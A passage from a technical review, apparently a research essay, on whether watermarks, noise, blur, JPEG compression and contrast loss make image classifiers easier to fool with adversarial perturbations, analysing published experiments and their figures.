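The white pixel does not protect the picture. In a linear classifier, a pixel with a negative weight lowers the score most at its brightest, and the logo has already made it that bright. An attacker starting from the clean picture could have moved it at most part of the way. An overlay stops the attacker from using a pixel only when it has already lowered the score as much as that pixel can. With any budget, the attacker can therefore reach a score at least as low as before, which is why 0.12 is still well below the original 0.20.

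Suppose an opaque white logo covers pixels 2 and 3. Pixel 2 lowers the score by 0.6 and pixel 3 raises it by 0.5, so the effects nearly cancel and the score ends at 1.1. The plain formula accounts only for the change in margin and gives 1.1/6 = 0.183, which would make the picture slightly easier to attack than the clean one. But the attacker can no longer use pixel 2, so the true figure is 1.1/5 = 0.22, which makes the picture harder to attack than the clean one.

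For small logos the loss should be slight. If a solid white logo covers 1/42 of a picture, and the weights are evenly spread with half of them negative, the attacker loses about 1.2% of the total leverage. A half-opaque logo restricts the attacker even less, because a pixel under half-opaque white lacks room for an upward step of 8/255 only if its original value was above about 0.94.

In a neural network, a pixel that can't move any further in the gradient's direction may not be at its most damaging value, because the gradient's sign can change with the pixel's own value and with its neighbours. At a white pixel, the gradient may point towards more brightness, which is impossible, even though a black dot there would do far more damage. An attacker can't tell this from the gradient at white. Networks also respond to patterns of light and dark, and on solid white an attacker can draw only the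 dark half of a pattern.

In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of the limits on pixel values by letting PGD push values below 0 and above 1. For adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy (the share of all test pictures still classified correctly under attack) was 43.2% with the limits and 43.0% without. They concluded that the limits did not explain the differences in robustness they were studying.

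That is weaker evidence about solid logos than it looks, because few pixels in ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures lie close to 0 or 1. By the team's measure, the limits reduced the room for perturbation about as much as fixing 84 of an image's 3,072 values at 0 or 1. When the team drove every value to 0 or 1 and retrained the network, attacks hardly ever succeeded, with or without limits, so this test could show little about the effect of the limits. The limits did hold back attacks on handwritten digits in pure black and white, although the difference was small in absolute terms. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, removing the limits raised the error rate under attack from 1.9% to 3.9%.

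### Loss of contrast

A semi-transparent overlay also fades the picture beneath it. Fading alone, if it halves the contrast of the four-pixel picture, moves every pixel halfway to mid-grey and gives (0.55, 0.45, 0.5, 0.4). The pixels' contribution to the score drops from 0.7 to 0.35. The constant b still adds 0.5, so the score is 0.85 and the minimum L∞ perturbation falls from 0.20 to 0.142, whereas it would have halved if b were zero.

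This happens because the overlay shrinks the signal but not the attacker's budget. Relative to the differences between pixels, a perturbation of 0.05 on a picture at half contrast is as large as one of 0.10 on the original. In this example, a half-opaque white sheet over all four pixels has the same effect as the grey one. It also brightens the picture, but these weights add up to zero, so brightening every pixel equally does not change the score.

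Many networks first rescale each picture to a standard brightness and contrast, as Ding and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks did. This undoes the fading, so the scores and the margin stay the same, but it also magnifies the perturbation along with the picture. At half contrast, the gradient with respect to the original pixels doubles and the minimum perturbation halves, a change that an experimenter who recorded only margins would miss.

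The argument has an exception even in the linear case. Fading moves every score towards the one the classifier gives to plain grey, which here is 0.5 in favour of "cat". If a doubtful cat picture scored 0.2, its score would rise to 0.35 at half contrast, making it harder to attack. But for pictures that the classifier recognises fairly confidently, lower contrast should reduce the minimum perturbation. Experiments mostly support this, including those Pan and Zufelt (2020) report in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, although they trained a new network for each contrast level instead of fading pictures for an existing one.

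A half-opaque logo reduces contrast only in the area it covers, and it also adds its own edges and brightness. Contrast loss therefore probably matters most for watermarks that cover much of the image, such as the tiled ones on stock photographs.

### What should happen if this is right

The theory makes different predictions depending on what the overlay does to the evidence in the picture.

| Effect of the overlay | Margin | Gradient size | Minimum perturbation |
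|---|---|---|---|
| Hides evidence for the true class | Falls | Unchanged in a linear model; may fall in a network | Falls, unless the gradient shrinks by a larger proportion than the margin |
| Adds evidence for the true class | Rises | Unchanged in a linear model; may rise in a network | Rises, unless the gradient grows by a larger proportion than the margin |
| Adds evidence for a rival class | Falls | Unchanged in a linear model; may rise in a network | Falls if that rival is or becomes the nearest, and attacks end in that class more often |

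The column on gradients is the least certain. Covering a dog's face may deactivate the parts of the network that respond to faces, which would remove their gradients. It could equally make the network depend on a few remaining details to which it is very sensitive. A mark that the network recognises probably adds gradients of its own, since an attacker can now alter the mark as well as the object. The only way to find out is to measure the gradient on the picture with and without the overlay.

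ImageNet's carton shortcut would make a good test because the same overlay should have opposite effects on different images in the same network. The Chinese characters in ImageNet-W raise ResNet-50's carton score, so they should increase the minimum perturbation for correctly classified pictures of cartons and reduce it for a picture of a goldfish. An untargeted attack on the goldfish should also end in "carton" more often than it does on the clean copy. For the version of CLIP whose carton probability hardly changed, any drop in the minimum perturbation should come without that shift towards "carton". If goldfish and cartons both became easier to attack by the same amount, hidden content or lost contrast would explain this better than the shortcut.

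An overlay's effect should also depend on its position. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, found that deep networks strongly tend to ignore features that do not help distinguish the classes. If a mark covers such a feature and does not match a shortcut the network uses, it should change the margin, the gradient and the minimum perturbation very little.

For any single picture, an experimenter can also check whether the margin and the gradient account for the whole change. The estimate is the margin divided by the gradient, so the minimum perturbation should change by the ratio of the margins divided by the ratio of the gradients. With the half-opaque logo on pixel 2, the margin falls to 0.75 of its old value and the gradient stays the same, so the minimum perturbation also falls to 0.75 of its old value, from 0.20 to 0.15. If a real watermark halves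 the minimum perturbation when this calculation predicts a fall of a tenth, other factors must explain the difference. These could be curvature, a different nearest rival, pixels stuck at their limits, or an attack that came closer to the true minimum on one copy than on the other.

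## What has been found when watermarks and adversarial perturbations are combined?

No one appears to have published the most direct test, which would put an ordinary visible watermark on photographs, run a gradient-based attack on an image classifier, and compare the result with the same attack on unmarked copies. The closest experiment was an attack on a network that reads printed text. Most of the other studies used hidden watermarks or computed the perturbation before adding the watermark.

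### Visible overlay first, attack second

On a printed page, an adversarial perturbation shows up as specks on the white background. In *FAWA*, Chen, Sun and Xu (2020) laid a grey watermark over the text and ran a gradient-based attack that could change only the pixels inside it, so that a reader would take the perturbation for part of the watermark. Their target was Calamari-OCR, an open-source network that converts pictures of text into letters. Each attack had to produce a chosen misreading, such as "hear" for "year". For comparison, they also attacked the same text without a watermark, allowing changes to any pixel.

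The watermarked text needed smaller perturbations. For single-letter changes, the mean squared error (MSE, the average squared change per pixel) was about 40% of that for unmarked text, and the attack took 78% fewer steps. Squaring exaggerates the difference, since 40% of the MSE corresponds to about 63% of the L2 norm. The MSE was lower with the watermark in 49 of 50 combinations of font, attack method and type of change. All of these attacks succeeded, with or without the watermark.

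These MSE figures seem to leave out the watermark. Turning a white pixel into the watermark's grey changes it by 81 brightness levels, so a mark covering 1% of the picture would add about 66 to the MSE, but many of the reported values are below 10.

The watermark had probably moved the images much of the way to the decision boundary before the attack began. Calamari-OCR read every picture correctly without a watermark. With a plain watermark, its accuracy fell to 77% for text in Georgia, 53% in Helvetica and 7% in Courier, which has thin strokes. Chen and colleagues also perturbed the watermark to make the network read the correct word. This restored accuracy to 100% with an MSE of only 0.2 to 0.6, while even the easiest letter replacements on watermarked text needed 2.8 to 9.4. Most of the misread words must therefore have been just on the wrong side of the boundary.

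Lower contrast between the letters and the background may also have helped the attacker. To turn the "a" in "parts" into an "o", the attack needed an MSE of 55.8 on a white background, 25.0 on a watermark and 15.5 on plain grey. The L2 norm of the perturbation was therefore about 33% smaller on the watermark and 47% smaller on plain grey than on white. If the grey was the same shade as the watermark, contrast fell by 32%, and in a simple linear model the minimum perturbation would fall by the same proportion. The measured reductions roughly fit that prediction, but they come from a single word.

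Chen and colleagues first attacked the unmarked picture, then put the watermark over the largest area that the attack had changed, which was over the target letter. A publisher would not place a watermark this way, and the placement probably makes the effect larger than that of a watermark in an arbitrary position. The gradient-based version of the attack also stops at its first success and does not shrink the perturbation afterwards, so part of the difference may reflect how efficiently it used its steps on each kind of picture.

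Keeping the perturbation inside the watermark should have required a larger perturbation, not a smaller one, because restricting an attacker to fewer pixels can never reduce the minimum perturbation. In another test, the team shifted the watermark about 10 pixels to the right, so that the attack could no longer change the target letter. For text in Arial, the MSE rose from 9.4 to 153.5, about five times the figure for unmarked text, and the success rate fell to 44%. This doesn't mean that a watermark beside an object protects it, because an attacker who could change any pixel would have attacked the letter itself.

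For photographs, the nearest equivalent is a blog post about CLIP, *Pixels still beat text* (Fort, 2021). Fort pasted handwritten class names onto CIFAR-10 pictures and then ran a gradient-based attack. These stickers are not watermarks, but they are visible overlays. With the correct name pasted on, CLIP's accuracy on the 10,000 test pictures rose from 87.37% to 100%. Small perturbations could still change its answer easily, and Fort concluded that the stickers had not made CLIP more robust.

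The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Fort showed individual examples and did not measure how large a perturbation each picture needed with and without its sticker. If the attack was allowed a much larger perturbation than either copy needed, it would have succeeded on both, even if the sticker had doubled the minimum.

Fort also restricted where the attack could make changes. One picture showed a bird with a sticker reading "deer", and the attack tried to make CLIP answer "automobile". CLIP's confidence in "automobile" reached 98% when the attack could change every pixel and 96% when it had to leave the sticker unchanged. When the attack could change only the sticker, it often failed at the same perturbation budget, perhaps because the sticker was small. An attacker can therefore overcome a misleading overlay without changing it, at least in some pictures.

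### Hidden watermark first, attack second

*A Watermarking-Based Framework for Protecting Deep Image Classifiers Against Adversarial Attacks* (Sun and Yang, 2021) uses an invisible watermark to detect tampering. The method divides a JPEG image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and hides four secret bits in the coarser light-and-dark patterns of each block, because FGSM alters those patterns most. A detector reads the bits and rejects the image if more than 1% of them are wrong. Sun and Yang watermarked 1,000 ImageNet images and then attacked a version of ResNet-50 with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

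The watermark alone lowered the accuracy of three networks by an average of only 0.63 points over the full validation set, although it typically changed pixel values by nearly 3 brightness levels, more than FGSM does with a budget of 2 levels. For the attack experiments, Sun and Yang kept only pictures that ResNet-50 classified correctly both before and after watermarking, which excluded any that the watermark alone caused it to misclassify.

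Sun and Yang's main result is that the detector caught at least 99.7% of the images attacked with FGSM or PGD when the attacker did not know about the watermark. This shows that the attacks break the watermark, but not whether marking an image makes an attack more or less likely to succeed. Sun and Yang report no attacks on unmarked copies, no success rates for marked images before the detector is applied, and no comparison of perturbation sizes.

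Their Carlini–Wagner figures come closest to a success rate. The detector let through 66% of the attacked images, but only 4.7% of all attacked images both got through and changed the classifier's answer, or about 7% of those that got through. Compression probably caused most of the failures, because the attacker had to save the image as a JPEG and the detector then rounded parts of it again. When the attacker prepared for JPEG compression, 25.3% of all attacked images got through and changed the answer, or about 41% of those that got through.

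Sun and Yang also tested an attacker who knew the whole scheme and preserved every hidden bit. All of these images passed the detector, but at most 1.5% changed the classifier's answer, because the rounding that preserved the bits also removed most of the perturbation. The rounding also happens after the attack, so the test doesn't measure how the watermark changed the image's vulnerability.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) likewise used watermarks as a defence in *Watermarking-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, and reported success against four attacks. Their method depends on a watermark that the attacker cannot reproduce. An ordinary logo does not meet this condition, because the attacker has the marked picture and can compute gradients with the logo in place.

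In one small study, *Exploring Secure Machine Learning Through Payload Injection and FGSM Attacks on ResNet-50*, Yadav, Niroula and colleagues (2025) hid data in 15 pictures and ran FGSM on the pictures both with and without the hidden data. The attack did not work, as the network classified 8 of the 15 correctly both before and after it, whether or not they contained hidden data.

FGSM also made the network more confident in its predictions on all 15 unmarked pictures and on 14 of the 15 marked ones. A working attack should make it less confident in its correct answers. Yadav and colleagues attribute the increase to FGSM steering the network towards a chosen wrong class, but their formula has no such target. A coding mistake, such as subtracting the gradient instead of adding it, is more likely. The comparison therefore provides no evidence about whether hidden data helps or hinders an attack.

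### Perturbation first, watermark second

Yao, Jain and Liu (2024), in *Adversarial Watermarking for Face Recognition*, perturbed photographs of faces and then added an invisible watermark. They used two photographs of each of 1,000 people and tested whether a face-recognition network would match each pair. The network converts each face into a list of numbers, and two faces match if the similarity between their lists is above 0.3. A separate network hid the watermark, a 48-bit message, in one photograph of each pair.

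The attack used 10 steps of PGD to choose both the perturbation and the message. It had two goals. Without the watermark, the perturbed face should match the person's other photograph as closely as possible. With the watermark, it should match as poorly as possible. The share of pairs that the network matched was as follows:

| Perturbation budget | No watermark | Watermark added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 73.9% |
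| 2/255 | 92.2% | 25.0% |
| 4/255 | 98.3% | 2.4% |

At a perturbation budget of 2/255, adding a watermark reduced accuracy from 92.2% to 25.0%, a headline drop of 67.2 points. The perturbation alone had raised accuracy by 10.4 points, because one of the attack's goals was to improve the match without a watermark, so the drop from the untouched photographs was 56.8 points. At a budget of 4/255, the headline drop was 95.9 points, and the drop from the untouched photographs was 79.4.

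The combination still did far more harm than the separate effects would suggest. The watermark alone lowered accuracy by 7.9 points and the perturbation alone raised it by 10.4, so adding the two effects would give an accuracy of 84.3%. But Yao and colleagues designed the attack to produce this pattern, so the perturbation's lack of harm by itself shows that the attack met its first goal, not that perturbations of this size are normally harmless to face recognition.

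The attack chose the watermark's message to cause errors, even for the 73.9% in the table. *Hide and Seek* (Yao, Grosz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same kind of watermark, hid a fixed message representing the letter S. With a similar network, marking one photograph in each pair reduced the share of genuine pairs accepted from 86.9% to 86.6%, a fall of 0.3 points, compared with 7.9 points when the attack chose the message. The two studies used different samples and matching thresholds, but the difference suggests that the choice of message caused most of the larger fall. The attack also chose the message again at each budget, so the figures in the right-hand column do not isolate the effect of a larger perturbation.

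Yao, Jain and Liu don't report an ordinary PGD attack on unmarked faces, which would aim only to prevent a match. At 2/255, such an attack might push accuracy below 25%, since it wouldn't also have to keep the unmarked face recognisable. Their experiment shows that a perturbation can stay harmless until someone adds a particular watermark, but without that comparison it doesn't show that watermarked faces are easier to attack.

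A perturbation can also work when someone later adds a visible watermark that its designer never saw. In *Watermark Vaccine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) wanted to stop networks from erasing watermarks from pictures. They computed the perturbation on the clean picture, with 50 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255, and then added the watermark. They chose this order because websites often add their logo last and may change it later. One version makes the removal network spoil the picture, and the other makes it leave the watermark in place.

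Both versions worked on the three networks tested, though to different degrees. With a network called WDNet, the typical error between the cleaned picture and the original was 3.1 brightness levels without a perturbation, 3.2 with random noise of the same maximum size, and 8.5 with the perturbation meant to spoil the picture. With the other version, the network changed the watermarked area by 28.0 levels instead of 52.8, so much more of the watermark remained. Random noise made almost no difference to this figure.

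Larger watermarks weakened the protection. As the watermark grew from 60 by 60 pixels to 100 by 100, the change that WDNet made to the protected watermark rose from 13.7 levels to 32.9. Without protection, it rose only from 51.6 to 57.3. Liu and colleagues explain the effect of size with a lower bound:

damage with the watermark ≥ M − (L + 1) · ‖w‖

Here M is the damage the perturbation does to the picture without a watermark, ‖w‖ is the size of the change the watermark makes, and L limits how much the network's output can change per unit of change in its input. The two deductions are there because adding the watermark can shift the output by at most L · ‖w‖ and shifts the picture used for comparison by ‖w‖. If M is 10 and L is 3, a watermark of size 1 leaves at least 6 units of damage, but with one of size 2.5 the guaranteed damage falls to zero. The bound assumes the watermark is simply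 added to the picture, so it ignores how an overlay fades the perturbation beneath it.

Liu and colleagues also report that more opaque watermarks weaken the protection, but their figures are less clear on this. When they raised the opacity from 0.45 to 0.65, the change to the protected watermark rose from 18.0 levels to 21.4. The change to an unprotected watermark rose faster, from 45.9 to 62.5, so the protection improved slightly in relative terms. The blending formula implies that the share of the perturbation surviving under the mark fell from 55% to 35%. The perturbation around the mark stayed intact, which may be why the extra loss under it mattered so little.

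The removal networks output an image, not a class label, so these results include no attack success rate or margin for a classifier. They do show that a perturbation can remain effective after an unfamiliar visible watermark is added. However, the perturbations barely worked on removal networks other than the one used to compute them.

### How far these studies can replace the missing test

Much of the other research on attacking watermarked images targets something other than a classifier. For example, the 2026 paper *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* describes small changes that prevent a decoder from reading a hidden message, regardless of how a classifier would label the image. *Adv-watermark* uses the watermark logo itself as the attack.

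The text-reading experiment by Chen and colleagues is the best substitute for the missing test. Its results make it plausible that a watermark over the part of a photograph that determines its label would reduce the perturbation an attack needs. The reduction probably won't be the same size for photographs as for text. Plain watermarks lowered Calamari-OCR's accuracy by between 23 and 93 points, depending on the font, while the large text in ImageNet-W lowered image classifiers' accuracy by an average of 10.7 points. A grey mark can easily disrupt a thin black letter, but a photograph of a dog usually has plenty of other detail that identifies the dog. The effect of a small logo in the corner could be too small to notice.

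Given Fort's examples, a helpful overlay is unlikely to make CLIP hard to attack, but it could still moderately change the smallest perturbation an attack needs. The studies of hidden watermarks can't settle this, because none usefully compares perturbation sizes on marked and unmarked images. The experiments that perturb the image first can't settle it either, because they start the attack from an unmarked image.

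The missing test would need little new material, because ImageNet-W already provides the watermarked copies and standard attacks can be run on both these and the originals.

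## Do noise, blur, compression and contrast changes make an image easier to attack?

Noise, blur, compression and contrast changes usually make an image easier to attack, at least when the network has undergone adversarial training. Researchers have attacked blurred, noisy and faded photographs far more often than watermarked ones. They have also mostly damaged the picture before attacking it, which is the order relevant here. For ordinary networks, there is less evidence and it is harder to interpret.

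### The largest test

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023; not the ImageNet-W team) covers 706 networks, nearly all of them adversarially trained, and about 60,700 evaluations under attack. It uses 15 corruptions at five levels of severity, including noise, blur, fog, frost, lower contrast and JPEG compression. For each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it also uses four sets of new pictures, three of photographs and one of artistic renditions of the objects. Under the L∞ norm, the attack had a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

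On average, robust accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 27 on ImageNet. Results on the new pictures make up half of each average, so neither figure measures the effect of corruption alone. One of the ImageNet sets contains pictures chosen because earlier networks misclassified them, which probably explains some of the larger fall.

The effect varied widely between corruptions. On CIFAR-10, fog caused a drop of 30 points and lower contrast a drop of 32, while the three kinds of noise caused drops of only 8 to 12. One network lost as much as 46 points under noise, but three others trained by the same method did not, so the method is probably not the cause.

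Fog fades a picture much as contrast loss does, and in theory fading should help the attacker. Fog and contrast loss also cause errors without an attack. Ford and colleagues found that, at the strongest contrast loss, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 55% of pictures correctly, compared with 85% for an ordinary network. Robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy on unattacked pictures, so the network had probably lost some of those 32 points of robust accuracy before the attack began.

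*OODRobustBench* used a fast attack, which might have worked better on corrupted pictures than on the originals. To check, it also ran AutoAttack, a slower suite of strong attacks, on ten of the networks. The two attacks' results never differed by more than 0.6 points on original or corrupted pictures.

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) reports a similar ranking for a very different attack on networks that keep adjusting to the images they receive. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded especially often under contrast loss and fog, while brightness changes were consistently among the least helpful to it. This is only indirect evidence, because the attack exploits the adjustment process.

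### Splitting the fall in two

Corruption can lower robust accuracy in two ways. It can make the network misclassify more pictures before the attack, and it can make the remaining pictures easier to attack. Dividing robust accuracy by accuracy before the attack helps separate these effects, because it gives the share of correctly classified pictures that the network still classifies correctly under attack.

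For the most robust CIFAR-10 network in *OODRobustBench*, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 76.0% and robust accuracy from 70.7% to 44.4%. The attack therefore succeeded on 42% of the images the network had classified correctly, up from 24%. If that rate had stayed at 24%, robust accuracy would have fallen only to 57.7%. By this calculation, about 13 of the 26 points lost in robust accuracy come from errors made before the attack and 13 from greater vulnerability to it. The split depends on the order of the calculation, and changing the attack success rate first gives 10 and 16.

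*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) gives figures for corruption alone, without new pictures. Wang, Ding and Wang ran 20 steps of PGD on pictures corrupted at the highest severity. In the table, the rows marked "corruptions only" show their results for a fully adversarially trained vision transformer, and the other two rows show the most robust networks in *OODRobustBench*.

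| Test pictures | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions and new pictures | 93.2% → 76.0% | 70.7% → 44.4% | 76% → 58% |
| ImageNet, corruptions and new pictures | 78.9% → 45.8% | 59.8% → 23.6% | 76% → 51% |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions only | 85.0% → 69.6% | 43.6% → 25.2% | 51% → 36% |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions only | 64.1% → 43.8% | 24.4% → 11.4% | 38% → 26% |
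| Tiny ImageNet, corruptions only | 58.8% → 19.5% | 18.6% → 2.6% | 32% → 13% |

The surviving share fell in every row, but the comparison involves two different groups of pictures, because some pictures that the network classified correctly when clean drop out once they are corrupted. This could bias the comparison in either direction.

The corruptions-only row for CIFAR-10 shows how large the bias could be. Of every 100 pictures, the network classified about 85 correctly when clean and 70 when corrupted, a loss of 15. The share of correctly classified pictures that survived the attack should have risen to 63% if the attack would have beaten all 15 anyway, or dropped to 40% if all 15 would have withstood it. The actual share was 36%, so the corruptions must have made some of the remaining pictures easier to attack, unless they also corrected a fair number of the network's earlier mistakes.

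Damage to the picture may not be the cause. Wang and colleagues also tested the same network on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10, with no corruption added. Accuracy was 72.8% and robust accuracy was 25.1%, so only 34% of the correctly classified pictures stayed correctly classified under attack, slightly worse than the result for severe corruption. The new photographs may be harder to classify, but the network may also be less robust on any picture unlike those it trained on, in which case a watermark could make the network less robust just by being unfamiliar.

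The surviving share also depends on the budget. If a picture's minimum perturbation falls from 9 brightness levels to 7, an attack with a budget of 8 that used to fail will now succeed. If it falls from 30 to 10, the same attack will still fail, even though the drop is much larger. A test at a single budget therefore can't measure how much easier a picture has become to attack.

Such ratios can also mislead when the networks being compared have different clean scores. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, tested small networks on medical images. One network kept 31% of its clean performance under FGSM and another kept 23%, but the first had a lower clean score than the second on most datasets.

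Li, Wang and colleagues report that the most robust networks lose the most under altered data. In their main CIFAR-10 table, the highest-ranked network lost 26 points of robust accuracy and the lowest-ranked lost 18. But the share of accuracy that survived the attack fell by about a quarter for both, from 76% to 58% for the highest-ranked network and from 52% to 39% for the lowest-ranked. Much of the pattern may therefore reflect the better network's higher starting accuracy under attack.

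### Contrast and image size

Pan and Zufelt varied only contrast. They prepared five datasets at half, original and double contrast and ran four gradient-based attacks with perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255.

Before the attack, contrast barely affected accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Accuracy was 98.0%, 98.3% and 98.4% from lowest to highest contrast. But under attack at a budget of 2/255, accuracy on the half-contrast digits was about 7 to 8 points lower than on the others, and with FGSM at 16/255 the gap reached 33 points. Higher contrast mostly helped on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 too, although at 16/255 accuracy was sometimes lower on the doubled-contrast pictures than on the originals. On ImageNet, every attack pushed accuracy below 5% at every contrast level, so Pan and Zufelt drew no conclusion.

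Each contrast level had its own newly trained network, which affects how the results should be interpreted. A network trained only on faded digits is familiar with them and can learn larger weights to make up for the lost contrast. The nearly equal accuracies suggest that the networks adapted. The half-contrast pictures were still easier to attack, probably because the same perturbation budget is twice as large relative to the picture's contrast.

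The experiment is therefore good evidence that contrast matters even when the network was trained on images with that contrast. It doesn't measure what happens when someone gives a faded picture to a network that wasn't trained on faded pictures, where the mismatch with the training data also has an effect. The contrast test in *OODRobustBench* comes closer to measuring that, but it doesn't separate the effect of contrast from the effect of the mismatch.

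Pan and Zufelt also resized the pictures, again training a new network for each size. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, half-size pictures were harder to attack than larger ones in all but one case. On CIFAR-100, the original 32 by 32 pixel pictures were harder to attack than either the 16 by 16 or the 64 by 64 versions. The CIFAR-10 results are less reliable because the networks for resized pictures were hard to train. None got above 65% accuracy without starting from the weights of the original-size network.

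Pan and Zufelt suggest that a larger picture gives the attacker more pixels to change. The extra vulnerability more likely comes from what a retrained network learns to do with the additional pixels. Enlarging a picture adds no detail, so a network could start by averaging the picture back down to its old size. That network would be about as hard to attack as before under the L∞ norm, because averaging can't make the largest pixel change any larger.

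*It Is All About Data*, a survey of 77 papers by Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), reaches the compatible conclusion that a network needs more training examples to become robust when each input contains more numbers. This finding concerns training, so it doesn't predict how resizing a single picture affects a network that is already trained.

### What errors in noise reveal about distance

For random noise, a formula links the error rate to the minimum perturbation. Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount to every pixel value, with a standard deviation of σ. Suppose a picture lies at an L2 distance d from the decision boundary of a linear classifier. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part is a single random number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the picture has. The error rate μ is the probability that this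 number exceeds d, so

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. For an error rate of 1% it is −2.33, so noise with σ = 0.1 gives a distance of 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 from the original, about 24 times the minimum perturbation. The noise still causes an error only once in 100 tries, because very little of it points in the harmful direction.

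Ford and colleagues used this formula to explain why misclassified pictures lie so close to clean ones. It also helps show that noise doesn't, on average, make a picture easier to attack if the classifier is linear. Noise moves half of the copies towards the boundary and half away from it, so the median distance stays at 0.23. About two-thirds of the copies end up between 0.13 and 0.33 from the boundary.

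Ford and colleagues cite a geometric theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, that holds for a boundary of any shape, including the curved boundary a network may have. If the error rate μ is below 50%, the median distance from the noisy copies to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). At 50% or more, the median is zero because at least half of the copies are already errors.

Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1. If it behaved like a linear classifier, it would misclassify about 12% at σ = 0.2. If it actually misclassifies 30%, the bound puts at least half of those copies within 0.2 × 0.52, or about 0.10, of an error. That is less than half the distance that the linear formula gives for the clean picture, so the noise would have made the typical copy easier to attack.

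The team tested the bound on five networks. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture and used 200 steps of PGD to search for the nearest error to each copy. The median distances were close to the bound, so for these networks, counting errors on noisy copies was a good way to estimate how easily an attacker could fool them on noisy pictures, without running an attack. The theorem only covers Gaussian noise and L2 distance, so it can't be used in the same way for blur, fog or a logo.

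### Compression and ordinary networks

Ordinary networks are difficult to test at the usual attack budgets because they misclassify almost every attacked picture. PGD reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of Wang and colleagues' ordinary vision transformer to zero on both clean pictures (from 96%) and severely corrupted ones (from 77%), so the test can't show whether corruption made the attack easier.

Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) also tried smaller budgets in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*. They compressed pictures as JPEGs, then ran FGSM or PGD on the compressed copies. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 at equal budgets. The network's accuracy was 79.3% before any compression or attack.

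| Budget (L∞) | FGSM | JPEG, then FGSM | PGD | JPEG, then PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.1% | 38.2% | 28.5% | 22.1% |
| 0.04 | 22.8% | 19.5% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 0.06 | 10.0% | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.08 | 4.5% | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |

Compression lowered accuracy by up to 6.4 points, except where the attack alone had already brought it too low for a difference to show. The paper's headline comparison shows a much larger drop, from 23.4% for FGSM alone to 8.5% for FGSM applied after compression. In the table above, the 8.5% is for a budget of 0.06, where FGSM alone gives 10.0%, so the two headline figures probably come from different budgets.

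The ImageNet comparison seems to have the same problem. In the paper's default settings, PGD takes 5 steps with a budget of 2/255 on the original images, but 10 steps with a budget about 2.5 times as large on the compressed ones.

Even at equal budgets, some of the difference could come from errors caused by JPEG alone. At a budget of 0.02, these errors would fully explain the FGSM result if compression by itself lowered accuracy from 79.3% to about 72%. To explain the PGD result, compression would have to lower accuracy to about 61%. Evans and colleagues describe the loss from JPEG alone as moderate, and on ImageNet it was 9 to 14 points with stronger compression. Compression therefore probably did make the images somewhat easier to attack with PGD, but by much less than the headline result suggests.

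Evans and colleagues also attacked six adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-100 with a budget of 8/255. Compressing the images before the attack lowered accuracy under PGD by 4.5 to 8.2 percentage points. They say the effect is smaller than for ordinary networks, but the results at equal budgets don't support this, because compression can't further lower the accuracy of an ordinary network that PGD has already reduced to zero.

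Their explanation is that compression shrinks the margin. They sampled a grid of slightly altered versions around each of 100 correctly classified pictures and found that the average margin fell as JPEG quality dropped from 95 to 10. But in this test they compressed each version after altering it, so most of the grid applies to a system that compresses every input. Only the centre of the grid, where the change is zero, shows the margin of a compressed picture before an attack.

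The paper also offers a short proof that a smaller margin limits how far away the nearest error can be. The proof is wrong because a cap on how fast the scores can change gives only a minimum distance to the nearest error, as in Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee, not a maximum.

### How closely does a watermark resemble these corruptions?

The 15 corruptions in *OODRobustBench* don't include logos or text. The closest are probably fog and frost, which lay a pale haze or a picture of ice crystals over the photograph, much like a semi-transparent watermark tiled across a stock photo. The results for fog and contrast make it plausible that such a watermark would help someone attack an adversarially trained network. The size of the effect would depend on the watermark's opacity, and the 30-point loss under fog is not a reliable estimate of that effect.

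A small logo in the corner is a much poorer match for these corruptions, because most of them change pixels throughout the picture, while the logo leaves nearly all pixels unchanged. A solid logo is more like "cutout", a corruption that blanks out a patch. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero tested cutout, but they attacked only clean pictures, so their results don't show whether a blanked patch helps an attacker.

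A watermark can also match a shortcut the model has learned, as the Chinese characters in ImageNet-W do for cartons. General blur or noise is less likely to do this. A watermark could therefore make some classes harder to attack and others easier, and averages over many corruptions would not show these opposite effects.

Watermarked pictures also often circulate as JPEGs, and compression can worsen the effect of other changes. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network trained on noisy pictures, without attacking it. It classified 57% of pictures correctly at the strongest level of Gaussian noise, but only 10% when it received the published JPEG versions of the noisy pictures, although people can hardly see the difference. If an experimenter compares a watermarked JPEG with an uncompressed original, the file format could therefore affect the result as much as the watermark does.

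## What changes when the classifier's own system pre-processes every image?

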